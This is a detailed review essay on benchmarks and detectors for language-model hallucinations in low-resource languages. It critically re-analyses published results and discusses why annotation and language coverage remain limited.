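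Measurement problems probably exaggerate this drop too. GPT-4o-mini translated the questions, and about one in ten of the translations the team checked had a fault, often in the spelling of a name. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer, so a correct answer that spelled Mertzon differently could count as a hallucination. This method agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time in English but only about 88% in the other languages.

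*Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) also links errors to how well resourced a language is. It reports fewer errors in Mandarin than in Hindi and Farsi, but three languages are too few to establish a trend.

Models probably make more errors in languages with fewer resources, at least when the questions are the same. mFAVA is weak evidence against this, because its questions differ between languages, its correction is unreliable and it leaves out the languages that GPT-4 wrote worst. The size of the effect is much less certain, because translations, references and checkers also tend to get worse as resources fall, and flaws in any of them can make a model look less accurate than it is.

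The gap also depends on the model. In MultiWikiQHalluA, the share of flagged answers was 53 percentage points higher in Icelandic than in English for Qwen3-0.6B, but only 16 points higher for Cogito-Llama 70B. Today's best models are far more capable than any in these studies, so their gap may be even smaller. But if the Icelandic detector raises more false alarms than the English one, there would be a measured gap even for a model that made no errors in either language.

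## Multi-Hall-SA and whether error detection works in low-resource languages

Neither mFAVA nor MultiWikiQHalluA checked its detectors against human labels in a low-resource language. The most direct way to test whether detection gets worse in such languages is to put the same errors into several languages and compare the results. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) does this for English and four of South Africa's official languages: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho.

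### Altered facts from a government website

The statements come from the South African government's services website, which covers subjects such as driving licences, citizenship and running a business. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads an English page alongside its version in another language and picks out five to seven facts that appear in both. It then makes the same change to one detail of a fact in both languages. The detail is a date or period, an organisation or person, a number, or a place, depending on what the sentence contains.

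In one original statement, the Department of Home Affairs issues identity documents. The altered version replaces it with the Department of Social Development. The test prompt gives the model the statement and the name of its language, with an instruction to answer in one word, either "factual" or "hallucination". Answering correctly requires knowing which department issues identity documents and, in the isiZulu version, recognising *UMnyango Wentuthuko Yezenhlalakahle* as the Department of Social Development. Because the prompt includes no source text, the main test measures factual knowledge rather than faithfulness.

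The test set has 3,500 statements per language, half of them true and half altered. For each of the four South African languages, two native or near-native speakers checked 500 pairs of English and translated statements, or 2,000 pairs in all. Their agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.83. Both annotators accepted 1,805 pairs, both rejected 158, and they disagreed on 37.

Ralethe and Buys present the 98% agreement as confirmation of the benchmark's quality, but that figure includes the 158 pairs that both annotators found faulty. The share of such pairs ranges from 6.2% in isiZulu to 9.6% in Sepedi. Since the annotators checked only a sample, the rest of the data probably contains similar faults.

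One of the paper's examples looks faulty. In the original statement, offices of SASSA, the social security agency, process grant applications in Pretoria, and the altered statement moves these offices to Durban. SASSA pays grants throughout the country, so the altered statement is probably also true, and a model that accepts it would be marked wrong for a correct answer. In one row of the released dataset, *Multi Hall SA*, the two languages were altered differently, with an invented phone number added to the English sentence and a mention of 50 steps added to the isiZulu one. Such mismatches seem to be rare, as the annotators found identical changes in 96.3% of the altered pairs.

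### Scores in the five languages

The table shows F1 for detecting altered statements. The four models have between 8 and 12 billion parameters.

| Model | English | isiZulu | isiXhosa | Sepedi | Sesotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
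| Average gap from English | – | 11.9 | 8.5 | 16.1 | 13.7 |

Every model does best in English and worst in Sepedi. All four South African languages belong to the Bantu family and none is noticeably closer to English than the others, so distance from English, which Ralethe and Buys suggest plays a part, probably doesn't explain why models do worse in Sepedi than in the other three. Faulty items may contribute a little, since Sepedi has the most pairs that both annotators rejected.

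Half of the statements are altered, so a program that flagged every statement would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.7. Llama scores below that in all four South African languages and T0++ in three. Both models still did better than guessing, since they flagged fewer statements and most of those they flagged were altered. Llama's accuracy over all five languages was 64.6%, and a checker that weak would miss a large share of errors.

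Switching from English to another language leads to missed errors more often than false alarms. On average, a model changed its verdict from "hallucination" in English to "factual" in the other language on 14.6% of statements, and from "factual" to "hallucination" on 4.7%, a ratio of about three to one. The paper gives 4.6 to one, apparently because it compares a percentage of the errors caught in English with a percentage of statements.

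Ralethe and Buys think models are more inclined to flag errors in English because of their training data. A simpler explanation is that a model answers "factual" when it detects no error, and it detects fewer errors in isiZulu. Either way, a newsroom or public office using such a checker will get fewer reported problems in isiZulu than in English, even if the texts contain equally many.

### What the 23.6% measures

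According to the paper's abstract, models detect "up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations" in the South African languages than in English. The number appears in two appendix tables, but it is not a count of detected hallucinations in either.

In one table, 23.6% is Llama's relative drop in F1, from 72 in English to an average of 55 in the other languages (17/72). In the other table, it is the share of Sepedi statements on which the models' verdicts differed from their English ones, in either direction. The abstract seems to mean Llama's drop, since it uses the words "up to" and that drop is the largest of the four models, but the paper doesn't say so.

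Even then, the abstract's wording is wrong, because F1 also depends on false alarms. Llama's F1 is 29% lower in Sepedi than in English, so 23.6% is also not the largest drop for a single language. The gaps of 8.5 to 16.1 points are clearer and safer to quote.

### Missing knowledge or weak command of the language

A model might miss an error in isiZulu because it lacks the fact needed to spot it or because it processes isiZulu poorly. In a second test, Ralethe and Buys therefore added up to five relevant facts to each prompt, taken from a knowledge graph available in all five languages. In the identity documents example, these included that Home Affairs handles the documents and that Social Development handles social grants. This is close to a test of faithfulness because the model can compare the statement with text in the prompt.

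The gaps below are differences in F1 between English and the average of the other four languages, newly calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Gap without facts | Gap with facts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.0 | 4.3 | 64% |
| Aya-101 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 47% |
| T0++ | 12.8 | 4.9 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 12.2 | 31% |

The paper reports that the facts closed 59.4% of the gap on average, but in the published scores the average gap fell by about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. All four models also improved in English, by 4 to 6 points.

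When given the facts, Gemma reached an average F1 of 87 in the South African languages, slightly above its English score without the facts. It could apparently read these languages well enough to compare a statement with a few short facts. Llama still had a 12-point gap, which suggests that weak command of the languages was a larger part of its problem.

Every statement also exists in English, though, and the models caught many errors there that they missed in isiZulu. They evidently had some of the knowledge but failed to connect it with the isiZulu wording. Gemma's results for each kind of error support this. Its gap was only 6.1 points for numbers such as "3.5%", which look the same in every language, but 15.9 points for organisations and people. Departments, for example, have different names in isiZulu.

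Two details make the second test hard to interpret. The knowledge graph covers 93% of the relevant items in English but only 86% to 90% in the other languages, so some of the remaining gap may come from missing facts. The paper's example prompt also includes English translations of the isiZulu facts and statement, possibly only for readers. If the models saw these translations too, they could have answered without reading any isiZulu, and the test would show little about how well they understand it.

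Asking each model to translate the statement before judging it would help separate the two causes, because a bad translation would reveal a language problem. Larger models may have a much smaller gap. In a preliminary check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered every question correctly on two common-sense tests in isiZulu and Sepedi, but the paper doesn't report how well they detect errors.

The facts also came from a nearly ideal search. Ralethe and Buys describe the improvement as an upper limit, since a real search system would sometimes return the wrong facts or none.

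### Detectors that read a model's internal activations

The models in Multi-Hall-SA had to judge statements by reading them. A detector can also look inside the model that wrote the answer for signs of uncertainty that may not show in the text. Datta and colleagues found large drops in accuracy on factual questions outside English, and also tested whether the resulting mistakes were harder to detect.

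The best method trains a small neural network to predict whether an answer is wrong from the model's last-layer activations at the first token of that answer. The network is trained on 80% of the questions, with labels from an automatic comparison with the reference answers. Two other methods need no training. They run the same question through the model 20 times, on the assumption that invented answers vary more than known ones. Both did worse than the trained network in every language. None of the detectors uses a source text, so the study tests factuality rather than faithfulness.

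The table compares English and Bengali, averaged over the four models. Guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 50.

| Questions | Accuracy, English | Change in Bengali | Detector ROC-AUC, English | Change in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77 | −64% | 79 | −6% |
| Countries | 78 | −64% | 84 | −2% |
| Official languages | 81 | −62% | 83 | −1% |
| Science exams | 61 | −31% | 80 | −18% |
| Humanities exams | 66 | −36% | 79 | −22% |

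On the first three tasks, the models got far more answers wrong in Bengali than in English, but the detector was almost as good at finding the wrong ones. Datta and colleagues think this is because detection is the easier task. A detector chooses between two options, while a model has to choose each token from a large vocabulary.

The comparison of percentages makes the detector look more robust than it is, however, because its ROC-AUC can't fall much below 50, the score for guessing. On the humanities exams, its ROC-AUC drops from 79 to about 62, so it loses roughly 60% of its advantage over guessing. The models' accuracy drops from 66% to about 42%, which is also a loss of roughly 60%, since guessing among four options gives 25%. On the science exams, both lose about half their advantage, so detection on exam questions declines about as much as answering does.

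For capitals, the detector loses only about a sixth of its advantage, so the finding holds for short factual questions. But the detector may partly have learned which kinds of question a model usually gets wrong. If a model's answers in Bengali about the capitals of American counties are rarely right, a detector can do well by flagging every answer about a county. That would help with these questions but not with new kinds.

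### The need for examples in each language

These detectors were trained on answers in the same language as the test. When Datta and colleagues trained them only on English answers, they lost most of their ability to detect errors in other languages. The Urdu figures below are ROC-AUC scores, calculated from the published percentages, for a version of the detector that uses the model's attention scores.

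| Questions | Trained on English only | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 52 | 67 |
| Countries | 56 | 77 |
| Official languages | 52 | 82 |

When trained only on English data, the detector was hardly better than guessing. Even in German, its average scores on these three tasks were 20% to 25% lower than in English. Adding training data in the other languages brought its performance close to that of a detector trained only on the test language.

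STEMF's judge did improve in Hindi after training on English articles, but STEMF trained a whole language model to compare two texts, a skill it could then use in any language it read well. The small network only learns patterns in another model's activations, and those patterns apparently differ between languages.

A detector of this kind therefore needs around 2,000 labelled answers per language for each type of question. Automatic labelling makes this practical where there is a list of questions with known answers, but the labels can be unreliable. In a check of 50 Bengali answers about official languages, a human agreed with only 78% of the automatic labels. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't provide for models such as ChatGPT.

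### Bangla and Amharic results from MultiHaluDet

In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) extended this approach to Amharic, which has far fewer resources than Bengali (also called Bangla). Their detector combines activations from many layers instead of using only the last. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate two English sets of questions, each with right and wrong answers, and ran the translations through two older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC for Mistral, then Llama.

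| Language | HaluEval questions | TriviaQA questions | Best other method, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4 / 98.5 | 98.3 / 98.2 | 85.1 / 83.7 |
| French | 96.2 / 95.8 | 95.5 / 94.9 | 81.3 / 80.5 |
| Bangla | 89.1 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 86.3 | 69.2 / 67.8 |
| Amharic | 78.5 / 76.2 | 75.8 / 73.4 | 54.1 / 52.6 |

Here, detection clearly gets worse as resources decrease. Alvi and colleagues explain that the two models have so little knowledge in Amharic that their activations contain less information for a detector to use. This limits the more hopeful result from Datta and colleagues, who tested only languages the models could at least partly handle.

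Bad translations may account for some of the drop. Three team members are native Bangla speakers and checked the Bangla items directly, but the team checked the Amharic by translating a sample back into English and comparing it with the original. A back-translation can read well even when the Amharic is clumsy or ambiguous. It is also unclear from the paper whether the detector was trained on examples in each language, which makes the Amharic scores hard to interpret. A ROC-AUC of 76 without any Amharic training would be impressive, given how badly English-only training worked in Urdu.

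The English scores of 98 are suspiciously high. In the TriviaQA set, the right answers come from the dataset, while Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, wrote the wrong ones. A detector could therefore separate them by style, without knowing which answers are right.

### Kazakh news and the style of machine-written text

Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues tested for this problem in *Lost in Speech* (2026). They collected news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh and had language models rewrite them with invented, contradictory or misleading content. Software then read each text aloud, and speech recognition turned the recording back into text. The benchmark has 12,013 articles and rewrites in all. Its labels depend on the source article, but the detectors never see that article, so the benchmark doesn't test faithfulness.

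Surprisingly, Kazakh had the best result on the original texts. The most reliable detector, a multilingual model called mDeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.89 in Kazakh and 0.84 in both English and Russian. But people wrote all the true articles in this data and models wrote all the false ones, so anything that makes machine-written Kazakh easy to recognise would raise the score.

To separate the effect of truth from that of style, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite true Russian articles without changing any facts. They also added human-written false stories that the Kazakh fact-checking organisation factcheck.kz had debunked. The table shows how often two detectors labelled each kind of text as false.

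| Russian texts | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35% | 22% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96% |
| True, rewritten by a model | 100% | 59% |
| False, rewritten by a model | 99% | 89% |

ReMBERT flagged every true machine-written article, so it couldn't tell true from false in such text. mDeBERTa retained some ability to do so but still flagged more than half of the true articles. Neither detector would be useful for checking AI-written articles.

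Both detectors did separate true from false human-written texts. Aristombayeva and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may have relied partly on style, because the true articles came from established news sites and the false ones from elsewhere. The researchers ran the rewriting test only in Russian, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in Kazakh.

The same weakness could affect any detector trained on errors that a model inserted. It is probably smaller in Multi-Hall-SA, where Claude changed only one detail of the sentence and the tested models were not trained on the data.

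Speech adds a separate difficulty because the recognition software got 34% of Kazakh words wrong, compared with 7% in English and 9% in Russian. The Kazakh figure overstates the damage, since a word with one wrong ending counts as wrong. But a native speaker who checked 120 Kazakh recordings found major differences from the original text in 38% of them. ReMBERT's F1 in Kazakh fell from 0.88 on the original texts to 0.78 on the transcripts, while mDeBERTa's fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. mDeBERTa's small drop suggests that either the transcripts lost fewer facts than the native speaker's check implies, or mDeBERTa doesn't rely on facts to detect errors.

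### Four Indian languages without a source

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write answers rather than detectors that check them. Fourteen models answered questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, and software compared the answers with a reference. The models had no source passage, so the benchmark tests factuality rather than faithfulness. It also includes mathematics and word-order puzzles that have little to do with either.

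The benchmark's most useful feature is that it counts replies in the wrong language separately. When instructions were in English, models replied in a different language from the question between 22% and 47% of the time. A correct English reply to a Hindi question scores zero under strict matching. Allowing for this and for small spelling differences raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.385. Without this correction, a reply in the wrong language can look like a lack of knowledge. Models still did best in English and tended to do worst in Odia.

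### Bengali judges that see the source

Unlike Lost in Speech and BHRAM-IL, BenHalluEval tests faithfulness to a source, at least in its question-answering and summarisation tasks. Adib, Sani and colleagues (2026) showed seven models either a Bengali passage with an answer or a health query with its summary, and asked whether the answer or summary contained a hallucination. The passages came with native Bengali questions from TyDi QA, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the faulty answers and summaries. A third task uses the same questions in a mix of Bengali and English, and a fourth covers mathematical reasoning.

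The table gives the percentage of correct texts each judge wrongly flagged and the percentage of faulty texts it missed. Balanced accuracy is 100 minus the average of these two percentages.

| Judge | Answers: false alarms | Answers: missed | Balanced accuracy | Summaries: false alarms | Summaries: missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9 | 17.2 | 84.4 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 90.2 |
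| TigerLLM 9B | 18.4 | 38.2 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 47.5 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 48.0 | 29.2 | 61.4 | 17.6 | 6.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27.9 | 65.8 | 53.2 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16.4 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 81.6 | 52.3 | 31.8 | 25.8 | 71.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 20.0 | 46.2 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 59.8 |

(The paper's text credits Llama with flagging 82% of the faulty answers, but its table and formula show that Llama missed them.)

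Of the weak judges, Llama accepts nearly every answer, while Mistral flags almost all of them as faulty, so the tendency to miss errors, seen in Multi-Hall-SA, isn't a general rule for low-resource languages. If Adib and colleagues had tested only faulty texts, Mistral would have looked like one of the best judges. TigerLLM, which was built for Bengali and has only 9 billion parameters, came second on answers but missed almost half of the faulty summaries.

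The low scores on answers may have more to do with the test items than with Bengali. GPT-5.4 wrote four kinds of faulty answer, two of which don't have to contradict the passage. One kind answers a different question. In the paper's example, a question about the capital of Bangladesh gets the reply that Bangladesh is a South Asian country. The other is too vague or too specific, such as "Some" in reply to a question about how many players are in a cricket team. A judge that looks only for unsupported claims could reasonably accept both. The summaries test faithfulness better because their errors are additions and contradictions, and five of the seven judges score above 73 in balanced accuracy on them.

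In the task that mixes Bengali and English, Qwen's balanced accuracy rises from 53 to 76 and Gemma's from 53 to 71. Adib and colleagues suggest that Roman letters help these models use what they learned in English. But the correct answers in this task are in Bengali script and the faulty ones are in Roman letters. The difference in script alone could make the faulty answers look odd, and most of the improvement does come from catching more of them. An experiment with both kinds of answer in the same script would show which explanation is right.

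Asking judges to reason step by step raised Mistral's balanced accuracy on summaries from 60 to 70 but lowered Llama's from 71 to 57.

BenHalluEval shows that a fairly small commercial model can catch most inserted errors in Bengali summaries when it has the source. The benchmark has no English items, so it can't show whether these judges are worse in Bengali than in English. For languages such as isiZulu and Amharic, a comparable test with complete source texts would be more informative than the existing tests, which mostly measure what a model already knows.

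## Which languages are covered and why most are not

Seven of the twelve benchmarks below have human labels in every language they cover, and of those seven, only mFACE covers more than 14 languages. In the table, "natural" errors are mistakes that models made on their own, and the last column shows when the newest models tested came out.

| Benchmark | Texts | Languages | Languages with human labels | Errors | Newest models |
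|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mFACE | News summaries | 43 | 43 | Natural | 2022 |
| SEAHORSE | Summaries of news and how-to guides | 6 | 6 | Natural | 2022 |
| mFACT | News summaries | 6 | 6 (nine articles each) | Natural | 2023 or earlier |
| HalluVerse-M3 | Answers and dialogue summaries | 4 | 4 | Inserted | 2025 |
| MEMERAG | Answers from retrieved passages | 5 | 5 | Natural | 2024 |
| MIRAGE-Bench | Answers from retrieved passages | 18 | 0 | Natural | 2024 |
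| Mu-SHROOM | Answers from memory | 14 | 14 | Natural | 2024 |
| PsiloQA | Answers from memory | 14 | 1 (100 answers) | Natural | 2025 or earlier |
| SHROOM-CAP | Answers about research papers | 9 | 9 | Natural | 2025 or earlier |
| mFAVA | Answers from memory | 30 | 5 | Inserted | 2024 |
| MultiWikiQHalluA | Answers from an article | 215 | 0 | Inserted | 2025 |
| Multi-Hall-SA | Statements from a government website | 5 | 4 (a sample) | Inserted | 2025 |

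The year for MEMERAG refers to the models that wrote the answers. Researchers have since used those answers to test judges as recent as GPT-6.1.

Together, these benchmarks have human labels in about 55 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. mFACE covers 43, and for 30 of those it is the only benchmark in the table with human labels. The 30 include Hausa, Kirundi and Tigrinya, but also Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. Japanese has plenty of text, software and research money, but these benchmarks contain nothing for it except ratings of short BBC summaries, the newest of which were written by models from 2022.

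MultiWikiQHalluA's 215 languages rest entirely on machine-made data. Thoresen and Smart, who had planned for 306, invite readers to generate the missing languages themselves.

### Sources from the BBC and Wikipedia

A faithfulness test needs source texts, and most of these benchmarks take them from the BBC or Wikipedia. mFACE is limited to languages in which the BBC publishes news, so it includes Kirundi, West African Pidgin and Scottish Gaelic but leaves out German, Italian and Swedish.

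Wikipedia covers many more languages, but the size of an edition is a poor guide to how many people speak the language. MultiWikiQA, the source dataset for MultiWikiQHalluA, includes Gothic, which died out centuries ago, and Novial, which a Danish linguist invented in 1928. Smart obtained 383 questions in Gothic and 385 in Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Novial has 1,066 questions, while Kikuyu, one of Kenya's most widely spoken languages, has 416.

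Careful teams also reject much of the text they find. For mFAVA, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wanted about 1,000 Wikipedia articles per language, but accepted only those with at least 2,000 characters and a minimum score for "depth", a measure of how much editors have worked on them. They also dropped articles that editors had tagged as unreferenced, unverified or unfinished, and they note that such tags are very common outside English. Hindi ended up with 186 articles, the fewest of the 30 languages, and Latin with 465.

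Many articles in small Wikipedia editions are also uncorrected machine translations. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything because he thought the edition couldn't survive otherwise. Volunteers who read and work on four African-language editions told the magazine that they estimate 40% to 60% of the articles are uncorrected machine translations.

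A faithfulness label can still be correct when the source is badly translated, because it depends only on whether the source supports the answer. But the benchmark is then a poor test of how well a checker works on text written by people who speak the language, and annotators may have to guess what a garbled passage means. Bad translations do more harm in benchmarks such as Mu-SHROOM, where annotators use Wikipedia to check what models write from memory. If the translation changed a date, annotators will mark the true date as an error.

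Strict filters like mFAVA's can remove most of a language's Wikipedia articles, while loose ones let machine translations in. Smart mentions no filter against machine translations for MultiWikiQA, so the dataset may contain many in its smallest languages. Multi-Hall-SA avoided the problem by using a government website instead of Wikipedia, but few languages have an official site with the same pages in English.

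### Thirteen languages with questions but no labels

A lack of sources can't explain every gap. MIRACL, the collection behind MEMERAG, has native speakers' questions and Wikipedia passages in 18 languages, but MEMERAG added faithfulness labels in only five of them. The other 13 are Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Yoruba.

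Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute their limited choice of languages to time and cost. They didn't choose languages only by the number of questions available, since they included German, which had 305 compared with 3,662 in English.

The labelling itself would have been fairly cheap. Each language took about 25 hours, so the other 13 would have taken about 325 hours, or fewer because Yoruba has only 119 questions in the set MIRAGE-Bench used. That would have cost $4,550 at the $14 an hour that mFAVA's annotators earned, or $8,125 at the $25 an hour paid for RAGTruth's English labels. Most of the MEMERAG team worked at Amazon, which could easily afford either sum.

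### Finding and training annotators

The 25 hours do not include most of the preparation. MEMERAG's team needed several pilots before its English annotators agreed well enough, and then hired native speakers through a professional vendor. A team adding Swahili could reuse the flow chart, but it would still have to find Swahili speakers, train them and check their work.

mFAVA shows how hard this can be even in large languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues recruited its annotators through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. It took them a long time to find people who could do the task properly, and most of these soon left, although the pay was above the minimum wage. Annotators also had to know English, because both the instructions and the Wikipedia article they checked against were in English.

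Platforms for hiring online workers also cover few languages. *Beyond Counting Datasets* (2022), a survey of how researchers build multilingual datasets, reports that Amazon's Mechanical Turk let researchers select workers by language for only five languages. The survey describes two workarounds, which are to test workers with a translation task or to translate the material into English and hire English speakers. The second is a poor way to label faithfulness because the annotators would be checking the translation, which may have lost or added details.

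Many annotation projects also set high requirements for annotators. For HalluVerse-M3, Abdaljalil and colleagues used two native speakers per language, each with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them first. Some of these requirements are unavoidable because the task involves close reading. But requiring good English excludes many otherwise suitable people in places where few speak it, and translating a few pages of instructions would be cheap.

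mFACE is the best evidence that a well-funded team can solve these problems. Google found people to rate summaries in all 45 of its language versions, including Kirundi and Tigrinya, although it had to recruit some of them abroad. Finding and training annotators therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than paying them for the hours they work, though an organisation can overcome it by spending money on recruitment. Nobody has published a full breakdown of these costs. Of 51 multilingual benchmarks that Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined, only 17 disclosed what annotators earned and only 8 described their backgrounds.

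### Missing software and training data

Software and labelled training data are scarce in most languages too, but this limits automatic checkers more than test sets. Aharoni and colleagues chose an entailment model for mFACE because multilingual training data existed for it. The main alternative, which generates questions from a summary and looks for the answers in the article, lacked training data outside English. Even the entailment labels in XNLI cover only 15 languages. For many of mFACE's languages, the team couldn't find a program to split text into words for scoring.

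This explains why so few languages have detectors, though it did not stop people from rating the summaries. LettuceDetect, the software behind MultiWikiQHalluA, supported seven languages before Thoresen and Smart added Danish and Icelandic, and the 30 detectors they released are all for European languages.

Human-labelled test data has to come before better detectors in these languages, or at least alongside them. A team can train a detector for Hausa on translated or machine-made examples, but without labels from Hausa speakers it can't tell whether the detector works.

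### Languages that models write badly

A text is hard to label as faithful or unfaithful when its meaning is unclear, so Mu-SHROOM's organisers accepted only fluent answers. Fluency errors were already common in Basque, and a language that models write less well than Basque might have too few usable answers for a test set.

mFAVA depended even more on fluent models, because GPT-4 wrote its test answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues first planned to cover 14 language families, but gave up on this because GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote languages such as Amharic and Tamil too poorly. The final 30 include no language from southern India and none from sub-Saharan Africa.

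This obstacle is probably shrinking. The team judged models from 2024 or earlier, and in *VoxSumm* people gave high ratings to Amharic summaries by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model. Languages that mFAVA had to leave out may now be practical to include.

Poor fluency also needn't rule out a language, because annotators can rate it separately, as they did for mFACE and SHROOM-CAP.

### Who builds benchmarks, and for whom

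Researchers tend to build benchmarks in languages they know. Mu-SHROOM, for instance, could include only languages that one of its organisers knew well.

The wider field has a similar bias. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* covers 2,024 papers published between 2021 and 2024. Their creators came from 148 countries, but China, India, Germany, the UK and the US accounted for at least 40% of the work. English was still the most common language, appearing in nearly 1,000 of the papers, even though the survey excluded English-only work.

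Public funding also follows national priorities. *Beyond Counting Datasets* lists the funders of frequently cited multilingual papers, and most are national agencies. The funders include the Catalan government's language-policy office and a language-technology centre in South Africa's Department of Arts and Culture. A language supported by such an office has an advantage over one that has as many speakers but no such support.

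Researchers also favour tasks that are easier to label than faithfulness. Of the 2,024 papers, 66.5% dealt only with tasks such as classifying a text, and 23.5% only with tasks in which a model writes one. Uppadhyay and colleagues found the same preference in their 51 benchmarks, which cover 219 languages. They sorted the tests into 15 kinds of task. The ten best-resourced languages typically had tests for 14 of them, and the 160 with the fewest resources for one to three. For languages with virtually no digital text, more than half of the tests were for translation or text classification, such as sentiment analysis.

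Some languages have only one dataset of any kind. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the share of such languages at 36% in their abstract, but their own count is 48 of 219 languages, or 22%. Either figure is high, given that nobody can check a result in one of these languages against a second dataset.

*The Bitter Lesson* found that 61.4% of papers used untranslated material, while Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 36% of their data was native and 56% was translated from English. The figures differ partly because the two surveys counted different things. A paper that translates one English test into 50 languages counts once in the first survey but 50 times in the second. Many benchmarks are native, but the ones with the most languages are usually translations.

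*The Bitter Lesson* estimates that all these benchmarks cost more than $11 million, though its abstract gives the total as "tens of millions". The $11 million figure assumes ten cents per example, which is far too little for faithfulness labels. At $14 an hour, MEMERAG's 400 English sentences cost about 88 cents each to label, because someone had to read several passages before judging each answer.

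AI companies may ignore native benchmarks even when researchers build them. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked at 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. More than a third included no multilingual results, and almost none used native benchmarks such as AfroBench and IrokoBench, which cover African languages.

Competitions draw researchers towards English too. HausaNLP, a group whose members mostly work at Nigerian universities, entered Mu-SHROOM only in English. Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) explain in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that they were short of time and that English has plenty of resources. Even in English, they had no labelled training data and had to generate 400 examples with ChatGPT. They couldn't have entered in Hausa, because the competition had no Hausa data.

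*The Bitter Lesson* describes a cycle in which models do badly in low-resource languages, so researchers work on languages where they can show progress more easily, and the gap widens.

### Translation as a remedy

Translating an existing test is the quickest way to add languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), which tracks models in the 100 most spoken languages, uses Google Translate wherever no human-made version of a test exists. It describes machine translation as worse than human translation but workable for languages that have nothing else. *Multilingual European Language Models* notes that professional translators are slower and more expensive.

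Human translation may not make a test much better than machine translation does. *The Bitter Lesson* compared how 30 models ranked on translated exam questions with how users ranked the same models. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.47 for the machine-translated version and 0.49 for the human-translated one. The gain from human translation was no more than 0.03 in any of the five languages tested. A set of real Chinese exam questions reached 0.68, which is the survey's main evidence for native tests. But this is one test in one language, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is unclear.

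Translated faithfulness data has a further weakness because its errors are ones that a model made in English. A model writing in Yoruba may make different errors, such as misreading a Yoruba passage. Translation can also break the match between an answer and its source, as sometimes happened in mFACT even in Chinese, which translation software handles well. Translated data is still useful for training a checker, but a speaker of the language has to confirm at least a sample of the labels before anyone uses the data as a test.

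### Machine labels and human labels

Machine labels cost far less per language than human ones, as the table shows. The PsiloQA figure is the total labelling cost divided by 14 languages, and the MEMERAG figure is 25 hours at $14 to $25 an hour.

| Labels | Cost per language | What it paid for | Languages with a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA, by GPT-4o | About $38 | About 4,600 training answers on average | English |
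| mFAVA, by GPT-4 | About $77 | 300 answers with inserted errors | 5 of 30 |
| MEMERAG, by people | $350 to $625 | 250 answers | All 5 |
| mFAVA, by people | About $916 | 300 answers | All 5 |

The machine labels are useful for training. They can't replace human labels in a test set, because the model that produces them is probably least accurate in the languages where no one has checked it. In mFAVA, human labels changed the estimated error rates by up to a quarter, even though the five languages tested were high-resource.

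A small native set is affordable and would show whether a checker works in a given language at all, which is the most urgent question. Suppose people label 250 sentences and find 70 unsupported. If a checker rejects 70% of those and accepts 90% of the supported ones, its balanced accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about six points. That is precise enough to rule out a checker that is hardly better than guessing, but not to choose between two good ones. Having two people label every sentence would double the cost but show how far to trust the labels.

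The 13 remaining MIRACL languages are the obvious ones to add first, because their questions and passages already exist. Hausa, Amharic and isiZulu would take more work, since someone would first have to collect questions and find suitable sources.

Public test sets also become less reliable as they leak into models' training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven recent models for such leaks on nine datasets by comparing their scores on the original questions and on reworded ones. On PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same, they found signs of leaked data in 68% of the combinations of model and language. For three newer knowledge tests, the figure was 2% or less. If a language has only one test set, a leak would undermine the only evidence available, so it makes sense to keep some of the labels private.

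### Annotation by speakers' communities

Volunteers can sometimes supply labels that no platform offers. Smart recruited MultiWikiQA's 156 volunteers through social media, and the languages they rated include Faroese and Udmurt, each with fewer than a million native speakers. Visitors could also ask Smart to make a survey for a language that didn't have one. But the volunteers only had to rate how natural 50 questions sounded. mFAVA's trouble with paid annotators suggests that many volunteers would drop out if asked to check 250 answers against several passages each.

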